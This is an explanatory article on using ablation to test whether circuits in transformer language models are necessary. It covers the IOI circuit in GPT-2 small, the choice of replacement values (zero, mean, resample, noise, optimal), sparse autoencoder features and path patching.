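# Using ablation to measure whether a circuit in a neural network is necessary

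## Circuits, ablation and what it means for a circuit to be necessary

Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. They run the network on an input, overwrite the activity of one part during the run, and check whether the behaviour persists. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. The part being tested is usually a circuit, a small set of components that someone has proposed as the cause of one behaviour. If the behaviour fails when the circuit is ablated, the circuit was necessary for it. The measurement takes little more than a loop over prompts, but the result is harder to interpret, especially when the behaviour mostly persists.

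### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the next steps in terms that later work on circuits has largely adopted. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which the model's layers update in turn. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last word of a sentence can copy information about a name near the beginning. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, small networks of units called neurons) process each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add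 their output back into it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer. Each contribution stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can directly influence a head in layer 9. The model therefore forms a directed graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can receive its output.

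Such graphs are dense. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and its graph has about 32,000 edges, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). A graph's size depends on how finely one divides the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) covers models of two to four billion parameters. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were single MLP neurons.

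### Indirect object identification

Much of the method comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small on a narrow grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model has to complete a sentence with whichever of two names is not the giver's. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary".

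Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this kind by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over more than 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those words, which makes it convenient for studying the choice between two names but limits what it measures.

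A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that attention heads in GPT-2 small do much the same, and they named the three main groups of heads after their jobs:

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
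- S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") work at the end of the sentence. They pick up that signal and use it to steer the name mover heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads also work at the end of the sentence. They attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output, which raises the logit of "Mary".

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Two of the 26 work against the right answer, and eight are backup heads, which do the name movers' job only when the name movers are removed. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the IOI task to study newer models. Li and Subramani ran it and five other tasks on Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models in 2026.

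### Circuits and ablation

In graph terms, a circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the model's components or some of the connections between them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define it as a set of edges that link input to output, and call all the remaining edges its complement. This definition doesn't settle which subgraph should be called the circuit for a task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and accept that the result varies with the search method. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five models, and found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation. "The IOI circuit" is therefore best read as a circuit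 for IOI, possibly one of several.

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its activation (its output on the current prompt) with a value that lacks the information of interest, such as zero, an average over many prompts, or the activation from a different prompt. The activation is replaced rather than deleted because later components still require some input in its place. The run then continues, and every later component recomputes its output from the altered input.

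### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation can test whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left to run. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

Shi and colleagues used a strict standard of necessity. Removing the circuit must eliminate the ability entirely, so that the task score of the model without the circuit is statistically independent of the intact model's score. They tested four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers. Only the circuit for induction, the continuation of a repeated pattern, passed. The IOI circuit failed, so the model without it still contained some information relevant to the task.

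Most researchers treat necessity as a matter of degree. A recent example comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, who studied how models make a verb agree with its subject ("The key to the cabinet *is*"). They take the average gap in log probability between the right and the wrong verb form, G, and measure it again after ablation, G′:

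necessity = (G − G′) / G

The result is 0 if the ablation changes nothing, 1 if it eliminates the model's preference, and greater than 1 if the model comes to prefer the wrong form.

"Sufficiency" can refer to more than one test. Yao and colleagues call a component sufficient if giving it the activations from "The keys to the cabinet" shifts the verb about as far as changing the subject itself would. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call activations "sufficient to restore" a behaviour if copying them into a run that lacks the behaviour brings it back. Neither test removes everything outside the circuit, so a component can pass either one while relying heavily on the rest of the model.

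A circuit can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Suppose a model solves IOI prompts by two separate routes, each with two heads in series. In the first route, head A1 finds the repeated name and head A2 uses that result to copy the other name to the output. Heads B1 and B2 do the same in the second route. Either route alone is enough for the right answer, so neither is necessary.

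| Heads tested | Answer when only these are removed | Answer when only these remain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Right | Right | Sufficient, not necessary |
| A1 and B1 | Wrong | Wrong | Necessary, not sufficient |
| A1 | Right | Wrong | Neither |
| All four | Wrong | Right | Both |

Heads A1 and A2 form a complete route, so they can do the task by themselves, but ablating them does no harm while B1 and B2 are intact. Heads A1 and B1 are the first halves of the two routes. They are necessary as a pair because nothing reaches A2 or B2 without them, but they are not sufficient because they cannot reach the output on their own. Neither A1 nor B1 is necessary by itself, since the other route still works, so a researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that none of the four heads is necessary.

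Chang and Bergen (2025) write in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it alone performs one step of a behaviour, and sufficient but not necessary if it performs the whole behaviour redundantly. They add that an entire model is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. Passing both tests therefore means little unless the circuit is also small.

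The problem in the first row of the table predates neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the logic of ablation to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause and would not have happened without it. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If either throw is removed, the bottle still breaks, so by Lewis's test the breaking depended on neither. Heads A1 and A2 are redundant in the same way as the two throws.

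In real models, the sets that pass the two tests can differ greatly in size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for distinguishing animate from inanimate things in four models, including GPT-2. The circuits that could sustain the behaviour alone were often large and spread out. Yet in all four models, ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges in the full model reduced a score for retained behaviour to below 0.1. Those edges are necessary in the ordinary sense, but the result is no evidence that they could do the task by themselves.

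### What necessity is relative to

A claim that a circuit is necessary has to specify at least the model, and sometimes also the point in its training. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1B, an open model with public training checkpoints. It got 99.0% of their agreement test right by step 2,000 and still got 94.8% right at the end of training, at step 143,000. Two attention heads controlled agreement early on, and a different head controlled it later. Ablating the early pair would probably give different results at the start and end of training, though the model's behaviour changed too little to alert a researcher.

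The choice of prompts matters as much. Many experiments pair a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which is changed as little as possible so that the right answer is different or absent. They then overwrite activations from the clean run with activations from the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging activations between these prompts identifies components that process who the person is. A component that determines that the answer should be a country has the same output on both prompts, so the exchange leaves it almost unchanged, however much the model relies on it. Replacing its output with an average or zero might have broken the behaviour, so whether a component is judged necessary also depends on the type of intervention.

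Whether a circuit counts as necessary also depends on the measure of success and the size of the components ablated. Li and Subramani scored necessity by how much ablating the circuit reduced accuracy, minus the reduction from ablating a random set of components of the same number and kind. Their IOI circuits were clearly necessary by this measure when the components were heads and MLP blocks, but scored low when they were single neurons. For a Boolean logic task, necessity was low at both levels. Changing any detail of the test requires a new experiment, so a full claim of necessity includes them all. For example, a claim about the name movers might be that replacing these heads' output in GPT-2 small with their average output makes the model rank the wrong name higher on most sentences from these templates.

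### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers can ablate features as well as components. A single neuron is often a poor unit for explanation because it responds to many unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that runs across many neurons (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to recover those directions. It approximates each activation vector x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction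 from a large learned dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current token. Training penalises large strengths, so nearly all of them are zero at any one time. A direction together with its strength is a feature. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, many of which each respond to one recognisable thing. To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its strength to zero. A strength of zero does not prove that the information is absent, because an SAE may split one concept over several features or fold a broad property into a more specialised feature (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies).

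### Three readings of a low disruption rate

The disruption rate is the most direct summary of a necessity test. It measures how often ablation changes the answer on prompts that the intact model gets right. If GPT-2 small answers 993 of 1,000 IOI prompts correctly and an ablation changes 50 of those 993 answers, the disruption rate is about 5%. A rate near 100% is fairly easy to interpret, provided the ablation has not broken the model as a whole. Low rates are common and much harder to interpret. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing eight features in an image classifier, one at a time, lowered the logit of the correct aircraft class by 0.098 on average and changed no predictions.

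A disruption rate of 5% is compatible with three explanations. The answer may never have depended on the circuit, although the circuit was active on these prompts, perhaps even in a suggestive pattern. In that case, a researcher should drop the circuit. Or the model may have a second route to the answer. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Here the researcher should look for the other route. Finally, the ablation may have failed to remove the information, because the replacement value still carried it or because it also reached the output through a part of the model that nobody ablated. The researcher should then repeat the experiment with a better intervention.

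## Choosing what to put in place of the removed activations

Besides leaving information in place, a badly chosen replacement value can do damage of its own and so raise the disruption rate. The value is also only one of several settings. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define an ablation by six choices:

- The granularity is how finely the researcher divides the model, for example into heads and MLP blocks, single neurons or SAE features.
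- The type of component is a node, an edge or a branch. Ablating a node overwrites everything a component sends out, ablating an edge overwrites only what one later component receives from it, and ablating a branch overwrites one complete path from input to output.
- The replacement value is what goes in the activation's place.
- The token positions are either all of them or only those where the circuit supposedly acts.
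- The direction is either to destroy the behaviour on a clean prompt or to restore it on a corrupted one.
- The set is either the circuit or its complement.

### Settings that test necessity

The direction and the set decide which question the experiment answers.

| Model runs on | Researcher overwrites | If the circuit is right, the behaviour | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | The circuit | Fails | Is the circuit necessary? |
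| Clean prompt | The complement | Survives | Is the circuit sufficient? |
| Corrupted prompt | The circuit, with clean activations | Returns | Can the circuit restore the behaviour? |
| Corrupted prompt | The complement, with clean activations | Stays absent | Can the rest restore it without the circuit? |

Only the first row fits the usual definition of necessity. The last row comes close, but it fixes the other components at their clean values, whereas a necessity test lets them change in response to the removal.

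Miller and colleagues tabulated the settings of seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same ones. Four ablated the complement on clean prompts, and three restored the circuit on corrupted prompts. The table lists none that ablated the circuit itself, although Wang and colleagues, for example, removed groups of heads in separate experiments. Much of the main evidence for well-known circuits therefore concerns sufficiency, and even those scores change when researchers use other settings.

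Some of the six choices follow from the claim. A circuit defined by edges calls for edge ablation, and one defined at certain token positions calls for ablation at those positions. The code must also ablate the intended component. An attention block joins its heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a single matrix, so each number in the block's output mixes contributions from all the heads. To ablate one head, the code must overwrite that head's output before the multiplication. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after the multiplication. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the program's scores for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with those from the correct method (r = 0.057), and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

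### Zero ablation

Let a(x) be a component's activation on prompt x, and let M(x; r) be the model's output on x when r replaces that activation. Zero ablation sets

r = 0

This needs no reference prompts and deletes everything the component writes, which may be more than the researcher wants. The activation is the sum of its average over some set of prompts, μ, and its deviation from that average on the current prompt, δ(x):

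a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A component's activation on prompt x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its mean over a set of prompts and δ(x) is its deviation from that mean. Only δ(x) varies between prompts. Zero ablation removes both terms, whereas mean ablation removes only δ(x), as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes in a study of attention heads in reasoning models. Later components have always received μ and may rely on it as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues suspected that this reliance made their zero-ablation results noisy.

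If μ is close to zero, however, the two methods are nearly the same intervention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them on the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations were tiny, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero. Much of the early work on circuits used GPT-2, so its warnings about zero ablation may apply less strongly to some newer models.

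Zero ablation can also enlarge the circuit by including components that do the same thing on every prompt. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer whose workings are known because researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses information about each token's position, which is identical for every input. Zeroing the connection that carries this information destroys it, while substituting the activation from another input leaves it intact. The connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation and unnecessary under resample ablation. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things.

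### Gaussian noise

The usual form of noise ablation corrupts the input and lets the damage spread. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings (initial vectors) of the crucial tokens, runs the model on the result, and takes the component's activation from that run:

r = a(x̃), where x̃ has embeddings e(x) + ε and ε ~ N(0, (3σ)²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses this factor of three and, for IOI, adds the noise to the second mention of the subject.

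Noise obscures information about the chosen tokens and leaves information about the others largely in place. Some of the original embedding may survive because the noise is added to it, so Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, class adding noise to an activation as partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement does not depend on the current prompt. Weak noise may leave the answer recoverable, and strong noise may push the model into states it never reaches on real text. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results are highly sensitive to the noise level, so a disruption rate from a single level means little.

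*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a variant that replaces the activation with a sample from a normal distribution, matching the component's mean and standard deviation in each dimension. This removes the original activation entirely, but sampling each dimension separately loses any correlations between them.

### Mean ablation

Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set R:

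r = average of a(x′) over the prompts x′ in R

It deletes whatever varies within R and keeps whatever is constant, so the reference set decides what the experiment removes.

In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over sentences that fill the IOI templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice in these sentences, so a duplicate token head's average output doesn't signal a repetition. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved that signal, and with it much of the head's contribution, because every IOI sentence repeats a name. The averages over the new sentences still carry the information that a name should come next, since this is true of all of them. The experiment can therefore test how GPT-2 small chooses between names, but not how it predicts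 that a name comes next.

They also averaged the activations separately for each template. The fifth word may be a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would have removed grammatical information along with the names.

An average can leak information too. If prompts differ in length, only a few reach the latest token positions, and the average at the last position of the longest prompt is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by taking one average over all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

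The average may also be a value the component never produces. If a head's output is always close to +1 or −1, its average may be near 0, and training did not determine how later components should respond to such a value.

### Resample ablation

Resample ablation takes a real activation from another prompt:

r = a(x′), with x′ drawn from R

In resample ablation, the researcher repeats the replacement for many draws of x′ and averages the resulting effects. Mean ablation averages the activations first and measures one effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that the two results can differ considerably. In a common version of resampling, x′ is the corrupted partner of the clean prompt x. Resampling removes the information that differs between x and x′ and keeps what they share.

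Each replacement is an activation the component actually produces, but it brings in information about x′. Li and Janson illustrate the effect with a classifier that sees only two inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information were merely lost, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

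The choice of donor sentence can affect the disruption rate. If the donor sentence for a "Mary" prompt has the answer "John", a name mover head would then promote "John", and the answer might change even if another route could have supplied "Mary" without the head. This would show that the head can control the answer, but not that the head is necessary. Donor sentences with three unrelated names largely avoid the problem because they favour neither candidate.

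Donors also need to match the clean prompt token by token. Li and Janson found that resampling losses were relatively low on a task with only one sentence template and high on IOI, whose templates put different words at the same position.

### Damage from activations the model never produces

An ablation can thus break a behaviour by deletion, which removes information the behaviour needs, or by what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the replacement gives later components misleading information. Spoofing may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, as in the classifier example. The replacement may also conflict with the untouched activations and put the model in a state it was not trained to handle.

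Replacing individual coordinates of an activation with natural values can still produce an unnatural activation, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations for some class lie in a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

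Replacement activations can fall outside the natural range without doing harm. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, the layer's output is the same as it would be without v. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. In the cases they call pernicious, the unnatural state activates pathways that the model does not normally use. These pathways may break the behaviour, which inflates measured necessity, or produce the expected answer themselves.

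There is still no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. A large distance between the altered activation and natural ones can be a warning sign, but harmless changes can be large too. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason, so there are no known cases to test a detector on.

Training a network with dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of it, can make zero a familiar replacement, because later components learn to treat it as a sign that information is missing. But dropout also trains the network to spread the same computation over several components, which makes each of them less necessary. A researcher can also vary the strength of an ablation by blending the original activation with its replacement.

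### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed a replacement that separates the two kinds of damage. They ask how well the model could do on a task without any information from the component. For a constant replacement r, the expected loss is

g(r) = E[L(M(x; r), M(x))]

where the expectation runs over prompts and L measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one. They use KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises this loss:

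r* = argmin g(r)

Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither g(0) nor g(μ) can be lower than g(r*). Random resampling draws r independently of the current prompt, so its expected loss is an average of values of g, which cannot be lower than the minimum. All these methods remove the same information, everything the component's activation conveyed about the current prompt, so any loss beyond g(r*) must come from the replacement value. For mean ablation, that excess is g(μ) − g(r*).

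If the output depends linearly on the activation and the loss is squared distance, the optimal constant is the mean. Transformers are far from linear, so researchers usually start with the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) allows up to 1,000 steps and stops earlier if the loss on held-out prompts no longer improves.

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks separately on IOI:

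| Replacement | Mean loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Random resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Same sentence with other random names | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For at least half the components, then, about two thirds or more of the damage under mean ablation came from the replacement value rather than from lost information. The paired sentences did much better on the median component, but their mean loss was about eight times the optimal one, so the remaining components must account for most of that gap. The guarantee does not cover paired sentences, because their activations still depend on the current prompt.

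Li and Janson also compared their method with adding noise, using GPT-2 XL and prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject's tokens reduced this to 12.3%, and using a trained constant instead reduced it to 8.7%, which fits the suspicion that noise leaves some information behind. When they restored clean activations to five adjacent attention layers at a time, the best group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise.

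The method has weaknesses as a test of necessity. There may be no neutral constant, in which case even the optimal one causes some spoofing. The constant is also chosen to minimise average loss rather than the number of changed answers, so it may not give the lowest possible disruption rate. More seriously, a constant chosen to keep the model working may activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task, which would make the component look less necessary than it is. Li and Janson doubt that models contain many such dormant mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity, but the eight backup heads in the IOI circuit give some reason to question this.

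*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce both the full model's right answers and its errors. Optimal ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with better-chosen constants, improved agreement for some circuits on a task about Python documentation, but large gaps remained on IOI.

### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, described in a 2026 forum post, shows how a change of value can reverse a conclusion. The experimenter trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on the output of layer 12 and selected the feature that scored highest for induction. It responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The experimenter then ran 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A, ablated the layer's heads one at a time, and recorded the change in the feature's strength:

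| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the feature's main source under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation. This may be because the feature needs the head's average output, μ, as a fixed offset but depends little on δ(x), the variation in that output between prompts. The head would then help the feature reach its normal strength without contributing information about which tokens repeat.

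The mean ablation result is still inconclusive, because the average may have kept some of the head's repetition signal. The experimenter averaged over the same kind of sequences used in the test, all of which contain a repetition. An average over IOI sentences would keep the duplicate-name signal for the same reason. Averaging over similar sequences without a repetition would be a better test.

The evidence is also limited to one model and one layer, and the experimenter did not try resampling. The qualitative result held for three separately trained SAEs, but the percentages come from one run. The experiment measured the strength of a feature, so it does not directly test whether the model's answers depend on head 3.

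### Which value suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| The behaviour needs the component's output, including any part that never changes | Zero |
| The behaviour needs a particular piece of information from the component | Mean over prompts that lack this information but otherwise match |
| The behaviour needs the component to register a specific difference between two prompts | Activation from the corrupted partner |
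| The behaviour suffers without prompt-specific information from the component, even with the least harmful constant in its place | Optimal constant |

Gaussian noise is rarely suitable for testing claims about necessity, because how much it removes depends on its strength. It is mainly a fallback for when no good corrupted prompt exists. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend corrupted prompts, partly because these prompts tend to keep the model's activations closer to their normal range.

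Researchers should report results for at least two replacement values, because with only one, they can't tell whether the result depends on that choice. The results often agree. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on five models with mean instead of zero ablation. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with one of their two search methods, average necessity was 0.59 under mean ablation and 0.56 under zero ablation, and the accuracy drops under the two types of ablation correlated at 0.97. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation.

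Different replacement activations can give different results, even in recent models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) obtained its circuits by replacing all activations outside them with activations from corrupted prompts. With mean activations instead, the circuits for the Python documentation task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, though one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

Disagreement between ablation methods can also help locate the cause. If zero ablation breaks the behaviour and mean ablation does not, the model may depend on the component's fixed offset, or the reference set may have preserved the relevant information. Testing a second reference set can help distinguish these explanations. If resampling breaks the behaviour and an optimal constant does not, the imported activation probably introduced misleading information, although the constant may have activated a dormant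 route. Because the reference set can affect the result, a report of a mean or resample ablation should state which prompts supplied the replacement, how many there were, and whether the researcher averaged by position or by template.

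## Path patching: removing a connection instead of a component

Ablating a head changes what later components receive, whichever replacement value the researcher chose, so the measured effect can differ from the head's direct contribution to the output. Suppose head A directly adds 2 units to the logit difference, and a later head B reads A's output. If B adds 1.5 more units once A is ablated, the logit difference falls by only 0.5. If B instead contributes 1 unit only when A is intact, the logit difference falls by 3.

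A head's direct effect is the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. The rest is its indirect effect, and the total effect combines the two. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that continue ordered sequences such as days or numbers, describes how to measure the total and direct effects. To measure the total effect, the researcher replaces the head's output where it occurs and then runs the rest of the model. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the whole model normally, then subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and adds the replacement, so that no later component receives the change.

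Total effects also don't show how components connect. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two structures. In one, A influences C only through B. In the other, A writes to C directly, and B reads A's output and boosts or cancels the signal. The two look identical when a researcher overwrites whole components. Path patching distinguishes them by overwriting what A sends directly to C while leaving what A sends to B unchanged.

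### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their IOI study. It needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a sender head and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final residual stream or one of a later head's three inputs: the query and the keys, which together determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it copies. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

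1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store those too.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender overwritten by its corrupted activation. Freeze every other head by overwriting it with its own stored clean activation. MLP blocks and layer norms (steps that rescale the residual stream before a component reads it) recompute as usual. During this run, record the value each receiver would take if it were free to change.
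4. Run the clean prompt a last time, changing only the receivers, which take their recorded values. Everything after them recomputes. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact model.

Freezing blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. It also prevents receivers from affecting each other's recorded values. If two name movers are receivers, a change in one cannot alter the value recorded for the other.

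Some researchers use a version of path patching that does not freeze the intermediate components. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version and notes that its scores therefore do not establish direct communication between two heads. Both versions are called "path patching", so readers have to check which one produced a given result.

### From the name movers to the logits

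Suppose the sender is head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero). The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names in the same places. The third run replaces head 9.9's output with its output on the corrupted prompt and holds the other 143 heads at their outputs on the clean prompt. Only the MLP blocks in layers 9 to 11 and the layer norms can change in response. The receiver is the final residual stream, so the fourth run only converts the recorded stream into logits.

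Wang and colleagues did this for every head at the last word of the sentence and averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs. Only a few heads in the late layers had a large effect on the mean logit difference. Corrupting the path from heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it sharply, while corrupting the path from 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so 10.7 and 11.10 are the two heads in the circuit that work against the right answer.

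The scores alone don't show what the heads do, so Wang and colleagues also measured where the three helpful heads attend. These heads attended to the right name with an average probability of 0.59. Wang and colleagues then computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called these heads "name movers".

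Path patching holds the backup heads at their clean outputs, whereas ablation lets those outputs change in response. This is why these path effects are large even though ablating all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5% in the earlier result. A large direct effect shows how much a head contributes in the intact model, but the model may still answer correctly without that head.

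Wang and colleagues then worked backwards, making the name movers' queries the receivers, and found four heads that mattered, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Corrupting all four paths at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so they named these the S-inhibition heads. They then made the S-inhibition heads' values the receivers and found the duplicate token heads and induction heads.

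Each step repeats the test for every earlier head, which takes a lot of computation in larger models. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads that score as unimportant under a pruning method that needs less computation, then runs path patching on the rest. This saved 60% to 93% of the computation on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Nodes, edges and full paths

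The connection from head 9.9 to the logits consists of 2³ = 8 routes, because the signal can pass through or skip each of three MLP blocks. Path patching as Wang and colleagues use it corrupts all eight, so "direct" in their study means "not through another head". The procedure in *Successor Heads* also excludes routes through the MLP blocks.

Edge patching is narrower, because each step into or out of an MLP block counts as a separate edge. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an edge's effect as the task score of the intact run minus the score with that edge overwritten. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm uses this measure, working backwards from the output. It drops an edge if the absolute effect is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that feed into it.

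Full paths are narrower still, and their number is the main obstacle to testing them:

| Unit | What the researcher overwrites | Approximate number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Everything one component sends out | 156 |
| Edge | What one later component receives from it | 32,000 |
| Full path | One chain from input to output | 10¹⁷ |

At each attention layer, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer, which makes 13 options. At each MLP block, it can go through or skip, which makes two. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹² paths over 12 layers, even without distinguishing token positions or the three inputs of a head. Adding a layer multiplies the number of paths by 26, whereas the number of edges grows only with the square of the number of components. Miller and colleagues say path-level evaluation is often intractable for this reason, and they left it out of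 their experiments.

Researchers can still test large groups of paths together. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a general method for this. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. The method gives every occurrence its own copy:

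G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

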